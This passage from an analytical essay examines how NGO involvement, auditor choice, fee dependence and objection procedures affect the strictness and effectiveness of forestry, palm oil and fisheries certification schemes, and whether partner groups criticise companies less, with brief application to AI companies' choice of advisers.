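Industry labels were stricter on one requirement. About 93% of them made companies supply performance data, compared with 79% of independent labels, although the difference was only marginally significant. Supplying data is usually cheaper than improving performance, so this result fits what Judge-Lord and colleagues found in forestry.

The labels' managers supplied most of this information by answering yes or no to whether a rule existed, so it doesn't measure how demanding the rules were. Industry labels were also less likely to appear in the sample. If that is because those with weak rules preferred not to answer, the real gap would be wider. The "independent" category is also broad, and Darnall and colleagues warn that some independent sponsors may depend on industry money and write weaker rules as a result.

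Founders seem to affect which subjects a standard emphasises as well as how strict it is overall. Jodoin and Johnson (2024), in *Intersections of Public Rights and Private Rules*, scored twelve forestry and fisheries schemes on 26 human rights norms, out of a maximum of 72 points. For most norms, a scheme got one point for requiring projects to consider the right, two for requiring them to respect it, and three for requiring them to protect and fulfil it as well. On clean water, for instance, a project might have to consider its effects on the local supply, avoid harming it, or improve people's access to it.

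The average score was 24. The FSC came top with 42, while the more industry-friendly PEFC got 30. This matches the other studies, but the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies fisheries and was founded by the conservation NGO WWF and Unilever, scored only 14. Its standard did not require the consent of Indigenous peoples or local communities, and its only cultural requirement was that management suit the "cultural context of the fishery". The FSC, by contrast, requires work near a newly discovered site of special cultural significance to stop immediately.

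Jodoin and Johnson suggest that the founders' purposes may explain the difference. The MSC has concentrated on the health of the oceans. The FSC included social benefits as part of good forestry, and three other forestry schemes committed to community welfare from the outset scored between 33 and 40. An NGO that helps found a scheme may therefore get strict rules on the problem it wanted to solve and weak rules on everything else.

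Other explanations are possible. Forestry certification is older, and older schemes tended to score higher, perhaps because established schemes compete on credibility once they no longer struggle to attract members. Indigenous rights have also gained more recognition in forest policy generally than in fisheries policy. With only twelve schemes, Jodoin and Johnson could not separate these causes, and they present their explanations as hypotheses. They too scored only the written rules.

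### How a stricter rival changed the palm oil standard

When an NGO wins strict rules in one scheme, companies may start another. According to *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), when an industry creates its own label in response to an NGO's, the industry's criteria are typically less stringent. LEED, the building certification programme, restricted certain plastics and forest products, and a coalition of industry groups responded by promoting a weaker rival.

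Economic theory doesn't always predict that NGOs will set stricter standards. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels* models competition between an NGO and a trade association. The trade association offers the stricter label, and the NGO in effect sets a minimum standard. An NGO might reasonably choose a weaker standard if many more companies would meet it, though in the forestry and ecolabel comparisons above, the NGOs' side generally had the stricter rules.

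Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024), in *Ratcheting up private standards by exploiting coopetition*, report that earlier studies of competing standards had found widely differing results. Competition improved some standards and held others back, while some converged on a middle ground and others settled into separate niches. Their own study used more than 160 interviews, along with documents and observation of meetings, to find out how competition made one standard stricter.

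The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) began largely through WWF's efforts, but most of its members are companies. In 2009 an RSPO working group proposed requiring plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which would have limited planting on forest and peatland. The palm growers almost walked out. The RSPO took four years to adopt modest rules, which only partly dealt with the clearing of forest and peat.

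Greenpeace had meanwhile begun to attack the RSPO's members instead of waiting for the RSPO. In 2010 it released a video in which a man opens a KitKat and finds severed orangutan fingers. Large companies began making their own promises to stop deforestation, but then found they had no agreed way to tell what counted as forest. Greenpeace, the Forest Trust and the palm oil producer Golden Agri Resources had been testing a method since 2011 that became the High Carbon Stock Approach. It relies heavily on satellite data and leaves less to an auditor's judgement than the RSPO's existing method.

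In 2014 several companies and NGOs inside the RSPO, frustrated with its progress, formed the Palm Oil Innovation Group and made the new method central to the group's rules. The RSPO responded with a voluntary extra certificate that did not use the method, and only six growers ever qualified. By then buyers faced a confusing number of schemes. In the RSPO's 2017 consultation, 54% of the comments on deforestation asked it to adopt the High Carbon Stock Approach. Two of those comments came from coalitions of dozens of large retailers and restaurant companies. Investors managing almost $7 trillion later made the same request in an open letter.

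The RSPO's members overwhelmingly approved the change in November 2018 and also banned new planting on peat. They had almost split over the same issues nine years earlier. Some growers still objected, mainly because the method could rule out new plantations in heavily forested parts of West Africa and Latin America. Supporters agreed to an exemption for countries with more than 80% forest cover, but its exact terms remained in dispute.

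Jespersen and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition". Companies competed to look greener than each other but also needed a common standard, because a company with a clean supply chain still suffers if the public thinks all palm oil is bad. Nestlé tried acting alone in June 2018, when the RSPO suspended it for failing to submit an annual report and it announced that it had a different theory of how to improve the industry. Zoos that belonged to the RSPO removed Nestlé's products from their shops, and Nestlé was a member again in little more than two weeks.

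The RSPO paid for part of this research, although its staff had no role in the analysis. Palm oil is also an unusually good target for campaigners, because satellites can link a cleared forest to a particular company and smoke from burning peat sometimes covers much of Southeast Asia. The same tactics would be harder to use against a danger that leaves no visible evidence.

### Founding, voting and commenting

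The forestry and ecolabel comparisons suggest that NGO involvement leads to stricter rules, while van der Ven found that comments were much more likely to weaken rules than to strengthen them. Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of involvement, and founding and governing a scheme may well matter more than commenting on its drafts. The founders of the FSC decided what the standard was for, and environmental groups have kept a share of the votes. Most of van der Ven's commenters could only ask for changes to a text that others had written.

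The palm oil case is a partial exception, because commenters asked for a much stricter rule and got it. But companies had already tried the method they asked for, and major buyers wanted it too. Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network, the most important NGOs in Jespersen and colleagues' account, were not members of the RSPO, though Greenpeace had once been. This is close to Baron's theory that campaigners outside strengthen the bargaining position of moderates inside.

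It is harder to tell whether founding a scheme or having votes in it matters more, since the two usually go together. An NGO did most to start the RSPO, but companies made up most of its membership, and growers were able to delay its deforestation rules for years. In the FSC, where the environmental chamber has as much voting weight as the economic one, NGOs could block that kind of resistance. If the difference in votes explains the difference in speed, NGOs need a continuing share of control as well as a role in founding the scheme. Two schemes for different products can't settle the matter, especially as palm growers may have had more to lose than American timber companies.

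None of these studies can rule out that companies in the NGOs' schemes were already more willing than others to accept strict rules. The 2010 revision is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the FSC added requirements to its standard after members had joined. The palm oil vote is stronger evidence, because many of the companies that accepted the new rules in 2018 were in an industry whose growers had threatened to leave over similar rules in 2009.

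## Did the jointly written standards stay strict and change conduct?

The FSC's rules for American forest owners are stricter than its industry rival's, but rules protect a forest only if auditors report violations and owners correct them. In Sweden, the choice of standard seems to have made no difference. Lambin and Thorlakson describe a study by Nordén and colleagues, who used forest inventory data to compare the FSC with the more flexible PEFC. Neither scheme led owners to set aside more forest for conservation, take better care of environmentally important areas or leave more trees and high stumps standing after felling.

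A strict standard can lose its force if the standard-setter depends on income from the label, if producers pick lenient auditors, or if outsiders who spot a bad decision cannot overturn it. Critics say the MSC, the fisheries scheme, has all three problems.

### Who pays for the label?

Companies that sell seafood under the MSC's label pay the MSC a fee based on the volume sold. These fees made up 7% of its budget in 2006 and 49.4% in 2011, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). The MSC's *Annual Report 2025-2026* shows that the fees supplied 93.2% of its £36.9 million income in the year to March 2026, while donations and legacies supplied 1.9%.

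A standard-setter with this kind of income earns more when more fish carries its label, so one huge fishery can be worth more to it than many small ones. In 2006 Walmart pledged to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011, and Christian and colleagues think this also pushed the MSC to certify large fisheries faster.

Fee income also gives the MSC a reason to be strict, because retailers pay for a label that shoppers trust. Dependence on fees is therefore only weak evidence of capture. But shoppers can't easily punish a scheme whose standards slip, because they can't tell from the fish whether the boat that caught it also killed turtles.

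The MSC doesn't audit fisheries itself. A fishery chooses a commercial auditing firm and pays it, usually between $15,000 and $120,000 for the first certification. The firm can expect more work from annual audits and later reassessments. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) objected that firms could therefore profit from interpreting the criteria leniently. Most large schemes also let applicants choose and pay their auditors. Fairtrade is an exception because it approves only one auditing firm, which it owns.

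### Do producers shop for lenient auditors?

Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, measured how much FSC auditors differ. She collected more than 6,000 observations of audit results from 2015 to 2019 for forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia. She also surveyed forest managers in 24 languages about what they paid.

An auditor might report many violations because its customers run their forests badly. Isman therefore adjusted for a large set of forest and audit characteristics, and used a statistical correction for hidden differences that could affect both which auditor a manager chose and how well the forest complied. After these adjustments, the most lenient auditing firm reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. An inspection by the accreditation body, which licenses the auditing firms, was associated with about twice as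 many reported violations.

Managers appear to know which audit firms are lenient. Isman estimates that on average they would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for an auditor that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. These figures depend on the assumptions of a model of the managers' choices. Managers would pay a similar amount to avoid changing auditors, which limits how much they shop around.

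The FSC's voting rules therefore don't ensure strict auditing. Environmental groups can vote for a strict rule, but the forest owner still chooses who checks compliance with it. Even without corruption, if some auditing firms are more lenient than others, they will attract more customers.

### How hard is it to overturn a certificate?

NGOs can also challenge individual decisions, at least in theory. The MSC's auditors score a fishery out of 100 on each of 28 indicators, grouped under three principles: healthy fish stocks, limited harm to the ecosystem and effective management. To pass, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle.

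To simplify, suppose a fishery scores 62, 85, 90 and 90 on four ecosystem indicators. The average is 81.75, so it passes. The auditor must set a condition that it raise the 62 to 80 within five years, but its fish can carry the label in the meantime. The fishery would have failed if the auditor had given 58 instead of 62, so an auditor who wants to keep a customer could pass it by being slightly generous on one indicator.

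An NGO that disagreed had 15 days after the final report to file a formal objection. Filing could cost up to £15,000 until August 2010, when the MSC lowered the maximum to £5,000. An independent adjudicator, typically a lawyer, could send the case back if the auditor had made a serious procedural error, got an important fact wrong or ignored evidence. If the dispute was about judgement, however, the objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision", so an objector with the better scientific argument could still lose.

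Christian and colleagues found 19 formal objections up to 2012, only one of which stopped a certification. It concerned mackerel caught by a Faroese fleet after the Faroe Islands left international negotiations and set their own catch limits. Marine Scotland, a government body, made that objection, so no NGO had yet won outright. Fisheries that were certified despite objections made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of the certified catch. Over half of that contested catch came from one fishery, for pollock in the Bering Sea.

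The case of Pacific hake shows how an objection could fail. The stock had declined sharply since the 1980s, yet managers set the 2008 catch limits at their highest level ever, and Canadian scientists wrote a minority report to protest. A new stock assessment in 2009 supported the scientists, but the auditor didn't consider it because it appeared while the certification was under way. The adjudicator accepted this and added that the fishery would have qualified even on the new figures. (Later estimates put the stock below its target but not in danger of collapse.)

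A certification scheme can also loosen a rule through interpretation, without rewriting it. The MSC's standard required respect for laws, and objectors pointed out that courts had repeatedly found the Gulf of Alaska pollock fishery in breach of national law. The MSC later explained that "respect for laws is different to compliance with laws" and did not require perfect compliance at every moment. No fishery could comply perfectly, but a reader of the original rule would probably have expected repeated court rulings against a fishery to count for more.

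Canadian longline boats fishing for swordfish caught about 20,000 of them a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles. Conservation groups objected to the fishery's certification, but it was certified anyway. Canadian fishermen who used harpoons caught only swordfish and had hoped certification would show buyers the difference, but they got the same label as the longliners.

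Several of Christian's co-authors worked for groups that had filed objections, including Greenpeace and Oceana, so they were hardly neutral. At least three of the failed objections also seem to have ended without a full ruling. One objector withdrew because of the cost, another did not pay the fee, and a third reached an agreement with the fishery.

Counting only refused certificates also leaves out objections that improved the terms of certification. By the MSC's own later count, objectors have challenged 46 completed assessments since 2001. Four in five of these challenges changed the assessment, and two fisheries failed to get certificates. In one case, the North Sea brown shrimp fishery agreed to do more to protect habitats and reduce bycatch (animals caught unintentionally). In another, a Chilean hake fishery accepted recommendations for equipment that keeps seabirds from hitting its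 cables.

*Alaska salmon fishery objection dismissal ‘seriously undermines’ MSC credibility*, from the campaign group SkeenaWild, says that about 95% of objections are dismissed. Two refusals in 46 assessments means that about 96% of the challenged fisheries weren't refused, so the two sides may largely be describing the same results with very different figures. It is unclear how much the changes in the other cases mattered, because a slightly lower score and a new duty to protect albatrosses both count as a change.

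SkeenaWild, a Canadian conservation group, objected to the recertification of Alaska's salmon fishery in 2024. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds settled a separate objection by agreement, according to the MSC's *Alaska salmon fishery recommended for recertification following objections*. SkeenaWild and another group went to adjudication and lost. An objector who wants new safeguards may therefore do better than one who opposes certification altogether. WWF has also filed objections, although it helped found the scheme.

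In February 2025 the MSC began a one-year pilot of a cheaper procedure. Assurance Services International, the accreditation body that oversees the auditors, now investigates most objections, and formal hearings take place only in exceptional circumstances. The MSC expects cases to take two or three months, compared with up to nine before. Objectors may challenge how the auditor applied the standard, but must take complaints about the standard itself to the MSC's regular reviews. When the accreditation body re-examined 50 old objections, it agreed with the adjudicators more than 95% of the time. This suggests that its decisions will be consistent with earlier ones and that objectors will win about as rarely as before.

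### Two broader verdicts

Some critics have concluded that the whole model has failed. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in 2020, drawing on a decade of research into 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set human rights standards for companies. The report found that the initiatives had not created effective mechanisms to protect people from corporate abuses, and called for more regulation. MSI Integrity also gave up its earlier line of work and turned to promoting businesses that give workers and communities a central role in their governance.

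Greenpeace International's *Destruction: Certified* (2021) reached a similar verdict on nine schemes for biofuels, cocoa and coffee, palm oil, soya and wood. It called certification "a weak tool" against the destruction of forests and other ecosystems. Auditors announce their visits, so companies can prepare, and dissatisfied clients can hire another auditor. Most schemes also let a company sell certified goods while another firm in the same corporate group clears forest. Greenpeace added that labels could increase the damage by making the products more attractive to buyers.

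In a draft of its scorecard, Greenpeace found that only Fairtrade and the FSC gave people from outside business a majority in their main decision-making bodies. Yet Greenpeace, which had by then left the FSC, named it among the schemes that had certified companies accused of breaking the standards or of links to environmental destruction or human rights abuses. The majority evidently didn't protect the FSC from weak enforcement. However, a list of accusations can't show how common violations were, or whether they were rarer than in uncertified forests.

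Greenpeace International sent the schemes its draft and published their replies. International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), which mainly certifies biofuels, called the draft biased, populist and full of false statements. Greenpeace had written that more than 90% of ISCC's members worked in the supply chain and only four were NGOs. ISCC replied that almost anyone could join, but it did not give a different count. It had a better answer on transparency, pointing out that it published audit reports even for certificates it had withdrawn.

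The reply also confirmed that companies were free to choose their auditors. ISCC argued that forcing companies to rotate auditors could help them hide violations, because a new auditor might not know about old problems. It said it had special checks for companies that switched. The argument about rotation is reasonable, but auditors still have a reason to keep their customers happy.

Both reports assess certification by whether it ended serious abuses, so a scheme that prevented a third of them would still count as a failure. To find out whether a scheme changed anything, researchers need to estimate what the same producers would have done without it.

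### Separating an effect from a selection

Producers choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that already meet the standard have the least to change. Because of this selection bias, a certified forest may be in better condition than its neighbour for reasons unrelated to the certificate.

For example, suppose that certified forests lose 1% of their tree cover a year and uncertified ones lose 3%, but that the figures were 1.2% and 3.2% before any were certified. Losses fell by 0.2 percentage points in both groups, so the estimated effect of certification is zero, even though certified forests lose tree cover at a third of the rate of uncertified ones. Researchers call this comparison of changes "difference-in-differences". It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, so researchers often start by finding uncertified forests that resembled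 the certified ones beforehand.

Most studies that compare changes in similar forests have found that certification had no significant effect on tree cover, according to Isman's survey of the research. One is a 2018 study of the FSC in Mexico by Blackman and colleagues. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, especially where few forests are certified, but several such results make a large effect unlikely.

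The evidence is mixed on the common suspicion that these schemes certify owners who were already careful. Isman cites two studies where certified forests were already better managed before certification. In the Mexican study and one other, the forests that later got certificates had already lost at least as much tree cover as the rest, and certification did not improve their tree cover.

Tree cover is easy to measure from satellites, but it misses harms such as poaching. *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zwerts and colleagues (2024) found more mammals in FSC-certified forests than in uncertified ones, with the clearest differences among large species and those most in need of conservation. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the FSC. But the study compares different forests rather than the same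 forests before and after certification, so the result depends on how well they were matched, and some certified forests may have had more animals to begin with.

The FSC also did better in Chile than in Mexico or Sweden. Heilmayr and Lambin found that it slowed the conversion of native forest to pine and eucalyptus plantations. A more confrontational campaign for the same goal achieved less than this collaboration between NGOs and companies. Clearing native forest is a conspicuous breach that even a lenient auditor would find hard to overlook.

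Certification can also affect producers that never join. In Indonesia, palm oil certification reduced illegal deforestation in uncertified supply chains but accelerated legal deforestation there. Comparing certified plantations with these uncertified ones could therefore give a wrong estimate of certification's effect.

Findings on people's lives are just as mixed. Marx and colleagues describe research on coffee growers in Uganda and Ethiopia, where Fairtrade certification improved children's schooling but did not reduce child labour. Rainforest Alliance certification reduced child labour, but it left boys' schooling unchanged and slightly reduced girls' schooling. Across the research as a whole, Marx and colleagues found many examples of real improvement, but no scheme, sector or region with consistent success.

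### When a stricter rule drives producers away

In 2014 the FSC changed its standard to require certified forests to preserve at least 80% of their "intact forest landscapes", large areas still in their natural state. The rule was unusually costly because it limited how much wood a company could produce. Isman and her co-authors compared forestry concessions with and without such areas, before and after the change. Those without them faced the same wood prices and politics but would lose little under the new rule.

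In Russia, concessions with intact forest became less likely than others to gain or keep a certificate. The researchers found signs that the FSC's rule helped preserve intact forest in the concessions that remained certified, but they found no matching fall in tree-cover loss, so it is unclear what produced the improvement. The companies with the most valuable timber to protect had the strongest reason to leave, and once they left, the rule no longer protected their forest.

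The area of certified coffee fell by 33% between 2017 and 2021, mostly because one scheme, 4C, shrank. Marx and colleagues suggest that 4C may have shrunk because a major revision made its standard stricter.

A voluntary scheme has to weigh how much it demands against how many producers will accept those demands. For example, 100 certified forests that each correct 10 violations a year would correct 1,000 in total. If stricter audits raised this to 12 per forest but ten owners withdrew their forests, the remaining 90 would correct 1,080. If much stricter audits raised it to 20 but 60 owners withdrew, the remaining 40 would correct only 800.

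Isman used her estimates to simulate stricter FSC auditing. In her simulations, raising auditors' minimum strictness by up to about 250% benefited forests overall, but larger increases did not because too many owners left. Suspending the most lenient auditing firm would reduce participation by almost 6%, but quality across certified and formerly certified forests would still rise by 2.5%. The suspension would cost forest owners and auditors almost $1 million. Isman estimates the overall gain at about $23 million, though this figure relies on what shoppers say they would pay for certified wood.

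She measures quality by the number of violations that auditors report, assuming that owners then correct them, so a violation that takes an afternoon to fix counts as much as one that destroys a habitat. Still, the result undermines a common defence of lax auditing, that stricter schemes would lose too many members. The FSC could apparently have enforced its existing rules much more firmly and still achieved a net gain.

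### Who changed, and what did they change?

Certification seems to have changed conduct most among producers that fell short of the standard but could meet it at a bearable cost. Marx and colleagues cite a study of tourism businesses in six Latin American countries, where Rainforest Alliance certification improved compliance with rules on protecting biodiversity, especially among businesses that had previously done worst. A scheme that attracts only the best performers can't have this effect, even if its standard is strict.

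The cost of a rule also affects which parts of a standard producers follow. Certified coffee smallholders more often adopted practices that also helped their finances, such as using fertiliser and other inputs more efficiently, than practices that might reduce their harvest, such as growing a variety of trees among the coffee. In Ghana, cocoa certification had a strong effect on basic farm management but a much weaker one on complicated measures to cope with climate change. Organic certification of coffee in Costa Rica is a partial exception, since it reduced the use of pesticides, herbicides and chemical fertilisers, which presumably worked for farmers. But a ban on chemicals is central to what organic buyers pay for, so a farmer can't easily ignore it and keep the label.

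Fisheries may change mostly before they get the label. Christian and colleagues discuss a study that the MSC commissioned in 2011 from MRAG, one of its auditing firms. After certification, the scores of 9% of fisheries rose from below 80 to 80 or more on the indicator for the state of the fish stock, while those of another 9% fell below 80. MRAG attributed the falls to changes in the scoring method. It found the greatest potential for change before the full assessment, when fisheries were trying to reach the minimum. Once a fishery met the required level on every indicator, it did not have to improve further.

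An evaluation that starts on the day of certification would miss those earlier improvements and make the scheme look less effective than it was. But a fishery that already met the standard would have nothing to improve before or after certification. To tell these cases apart, researchers need records from before the fishery considered applying, and from similar fisheries that never did.

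## Do organisations that help write the rules criticise less afterwards?

In the late 1990s Greenpeace campaigned against Coca-Cola over hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases found in refrigerators. Coca-Cola responded by working with Greenpeace on refrigeration technology, and Greenpeace stopped campaigning against it on air emissions and climate change. Other environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club, also challenged the company less. Public challenges from groups other than Greenpeace fell from an average of four a year in the four years before the partnership to one every two years in the four years after it.

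*The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), a doctoral thesis on companies and environmental groups, contrasts this with the forestry company Weyerhaeuser, which faced no fewer challenges after partnering with the Nature Conservancy and Conservation International. To find out what usually happens, Odziemkowska and Mary-Hunter McDonnell searched North American news reports and press releases from 2002 to 2012 for dealings between 110 environmental groups and a sample of large American companies. They recorded 1,823 dealings involving 179 of the companies, some hostile (protests, boycotts, lawsuits and shareholder proposals) and some cooperative. They counted a partnership only if both sides committed resources to joint work, which excluded donations and logo licences.

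The study leaves out each company's own partners, so it tests the broader question of whether the rest of the movement criticises a company less after a partnership, not whether the partner itself does. Companies with partners averaged 0.96 challenges in the four years before a partnership and 0.81 in the four years after. This fall of about 16% was much smaller than Coca-Cola's.

Companies whose partner had publicly challenged at least one company in the previous year averaged 0.62 challenges from other groups, compared with 1.38 for companies with less confrontational partners. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each company's size, press coverage, environmental record and number of challenges the year before. Odziemkowska and McDonnell think that other activists learn more from a company's partnership with a confrontational group than from one with a group that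 regularly works with companies. The partner's standing in Washington, measured by how often it testified to Congress, had no detectable effect.

Ties between groups also seemed to reduce criticism. If a group had challenged a company once, and then shared a board member with the company's new partner, it made an estimated 0.20 fewer challenges the following year. The effect was significant in partnerships between one company and one group, but not in larger consortiums.

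The result about shared directors rests on very few cases, however. Only about one in a thousand of the 131,921 yearly pairings of a company with a group, or roughly 130, involved both a shared director and a one-to-one partnership. The model's estimate for these pairings is extreme (a coefficient of about −16 on a logarithmic scale), which probably means the groups made no challenges. But at the sample's average rate of 0.004 challenges per pairing, 130 pairings would produce only about half a challenge. Well-connected groups challenge companies more often than average, so the expected number was probably higher, but zero would still not be very surprising.

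The published version, *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024), covers 136 groups and 600 companies and reaches similar conclusions. Companies faced less hostility if their partner was well connected and had a reason to speak well of them, or if the partner was known for confrontation. Criticism from outside the movement, including from the media, also fell.

This also counts against the strictness claim. If, as Baron argues, a moderate group gets its bargaining power from outside radicals, a partnership that calms the radicals leaves the group with less power when the rules are next revised.

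### Silence or a better opinion?

Other groups might criticise the company less because it has improved, because they expect it to improve, or because an allied group has asked them to. An executive quoted in McDonnell's earlier research said that if Greenpeace threatened a company working with PETA, the company would count on PETA to call Greenpeace and vouch for it as "one of the good guys."

PETA might say this because it had seen the company's work from the inside and was impressed. It might also be protecting itself, since a scandal at the company would embarrass PETA. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) studied this risk to environmental groups using the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Fear of embarrassment can lead a group either to defend the company or to distance itself quickly.

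Odziemkowska and McDonnell tried to separate these explanations by dividing partnerships into two kinds. Some aimed to improve the company's own environmental performance, for example by reducing its waste. Others were directed outside the company, such as a jointly sponsored education programme. If activists held back because they expected the company to improve, the effect should have been stronger for the first kind. But the partner's reputation for confrontation had a significant effect only in the second kind, and the effect of shared directors was almost identical in both.

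The researchers conclude that expected improvement probably doesn't explain their results. They also controlled for a rating of each company's environmental problems, so large improvements that had already happened should not explain them either. But the rating only counts problems in seven broad categories, such as hazardous waste and climate change, so a company could improve a good deal without changing its score. Odziemkowska acknowledges that the study did not examine whether the partnerships changed what the companies did.

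The same test is a reason for caution in applying the findings to safety policies. Helping a company write its own rules is much more like a partnership to improve its performance than like a joint education programme, and the reputation effect was not significant in partnerships of that kind. That leaves the result about shared directors, which is based on about 130 pairings.

Timing is another problem. In a separate chapter covering 25 years, Odziemkowska found that companies were more likely to form partnerships when the movement had been attacking them and when they had a record of responding well to activists. A company at the height of a scandal would probably face fewer protests a few years later even without a partner. Controlling for the previous year's challenges partly addresses this, and the 2024 article goes further by using differences in companies' and groups' willingness to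 collaborate that were unrelated to the hostility between them.

There is less evidence on the partners themselves. Odziemkowska describes a 2016 study by McDonnell in which companies that had sponsored a social campaign jointly with activists faced 56% fewer hostile campaigns the next year, a figure that includes campaigns by activists other than the partner. A simple comparison of partners with other groups would be misleading, because they differ from the start. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had the most partnerships in the 2002–2012 data, 15 of them one-to-one and 11 with several members, but it was not among the ten groups that challenged companies most often. The Sierra Club led that list with 130 challenges, followed by Greenpeace with 92. EDF would look less critical than the Sierra Club even if its partnerships had not affected what it said.

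A partnership can also provoke criticism from other groups. When the Canadian group Pollution Probe agreed to endorse a grocery chain's products, Greenpeace criticised the deal, demonstrated at the shops and handed out satirical leaflets.

### When the company is also a donor

A group that advises a company may also take its money, and the effects of money are easier to study. American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments on them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether non-profits' comments came to resemble those of companies that had given them grants. They studied comments made from 2003 to 2016 by 892 large companies and by about 11,000 non-profits that had each received at least one grant from a corporate foundation.

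This study of donations shows whether a financial tie changes what a non-profit says in public on a subject the company cares about. It doesn't measure how often non-profits criticised their donors, because the comments they made were about government rules. The non-profits also had not necessarily helped any company write its policies.

In a typical year, the chance that a given company and a given non-profit would comment on the same rule was 0.175%, because most pairs had nothing in common. If the company had donated to the non-profit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points, or 76%, higher. Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself in other years, so the result doesn't just reflect drug companies giving to health charities. In their strictest test, donations made the year after a comment showed no such association, which counts against the idea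 that companies were rewarding non-profits for comments already filed.

After a recent donation, the comments of a company and a non-profit were also more similar than that pair's comments usually were. The difference was small, at 6.1% of a standard deviation, and only marginally significant. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the words in the comments, giving more weight to unusual ones.

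Similar words can express opposite opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared how negative the comments were. They found no sign that recipients were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. They also found no sign that the recipients' tone had moved closer to the donors', a shift one might expect if companies were simply buying opinions.

Such evidence is hard to interpret. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing and credit for poorer families. The next year, in comments on a proposed mortgage rule, both objected that it would shut out borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. The bank had a commercial interest in a looser rule, but Greenlining's members had an interest in one too, and Greenlining might have written the same thing without the grant. Bertrand and colleagues say they don't mean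 to suggest that anyone was deceptive.

The researchers offer two explanations for their findings overall. Non-profits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may find non-profits that already agree with them and fund them to speak up. To test these explanations, the researchers compared comments to the same agency from companies in the same industry and non-profits of the same type. The increase in similarity shrank to 3.2% of a standard deviation and was again only marginally significant. They accept that a company might donate just when a non-profit happens to agree with it on a new issue, but doubt that companies can time their donations so precisely.

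A clearer case of a changed opinion comes from dentistry. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave it $1 million, the association described the scientific evidence as "unclear". A single case could be a coincidence, but better behaviour by Coca-Cola can't explain the change, because soft drinks had not become any better for teeth.

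Bertrand and colleagues estimate that companies gave $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules, nearly half of what the companies spent on lobbying the agencies. When a non-profit that had recently received a company's donation also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. Regulators often don't know about the donations, so they may mistake comments from non-profits a company funds for independent support.

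That can happen even if no non-profit changes its mind. Suppose ten groups have opinions on a rule, five on each side, and each can comment only if somebody funds it. If a company funds the five that agree with it, the regulator hears only from that side. An AI company that chose only sympathetic advisers could create the same impression of agreement without persuading or silencing anybody. Refusing company money, as METR does, protects a group from financial pressure, but readers would still need to know which other groups the company had declined to consult.

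Bertrand and colleagues compare the same company and group over time, which is better for detecting a change in what the group says, but Odziemkowska and McDonnell have the better measure of hostility. Neither study compares how a group responds when a partner and a non-partner commit the same breach. For now, the closest evidence on that comes from the history of particular partnerships.

### Four partnerships

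The table compares four of the best-known cases. In each, a civil society organisation helped create a policy or standard and later had reason to comment on how it was working.

| | EDF and McDonald's | Conservation International and Starbucks | Greenpeace and Asia Pulp & Paper | WWF and the MSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | EDF took no payment | Starbucks has funded Conservation International | Greenpeace takes no company money | WWF and Unilever backed the launch; label fees now pay for most of it |
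| What they produced | Waste policy and action plan, 1991 | Coffee-buying standard, 2004 | Forest conservation policy, 2013 | Standard for sustainable fishing |
| Who checked | The partners reported results themselves | Outside inspectors; Conservation International evaluated the programme | Greenpeace and, for the company, the Rainforest Alliance | Commercial auditors |
| What the organisation said later | Celebrated the results | Largely favourable | Ended its engagement in 2018 | Opposed some certificates but kept supporting the scheme |

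Environmentalists often targeted McDonald's in the 1980s, largely because of its foam burger boxes. In 1990 the company set up a task force with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). The Los Angeles Times, in *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, reported that both sides were wary. McDonald's could not use EDF's name in its promotions and did not promise to follow EDF's advice, and the two had not agreed to publish a joint report.

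That autumn McDonald's told EDF that it planned to extend foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF argued against the plan by phone and in meetings, and within about two weeks McDonald's announced that it would phase out the foam boxes instead. According to a senior vice president, the decisive argument was that paper would make the packaging 90% less bulky. Recycling in restaurants would also have missed the 60% of packages that customers took away. EDF also told the company how environmentalists would see the decision.

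EDF had long preferred paper to foam, so it did not give up its own position to keep its access. McDonald's reversed a plan shortly after EDF objected to it, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. But *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly*, a critical column in the same newspaper, pointed out that Berkeley, Portland, Minneapolis and Newark had passed ordinances against foam food packaging, and that the threat of more laws may also have helped to persuade McDonald's.

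The task force had meant only to recommend options. By April 1991 it had produced a company-wide waste reduction policy and a detailed action plan, both already in effect, according to a passage of its report read out at a later libel trial and preserved in McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994). McDonald's restaurants had been sending two million pounds of rubbish a day to landfills and incinerators, the Roanoke Times reported that month. The partnership eventually eliminated 30% of the waste, according to Odziemkowska's later article for business readers, *Friend or foe?*

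Access also changed what EDF looked at. In *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste*, EDF says that nearly 80% of the waste came from behind the counter, in food preparation and supply, where customers and protesters could not see it. A group without that access might have kept criticising the burger boxes and missed most of the waste.

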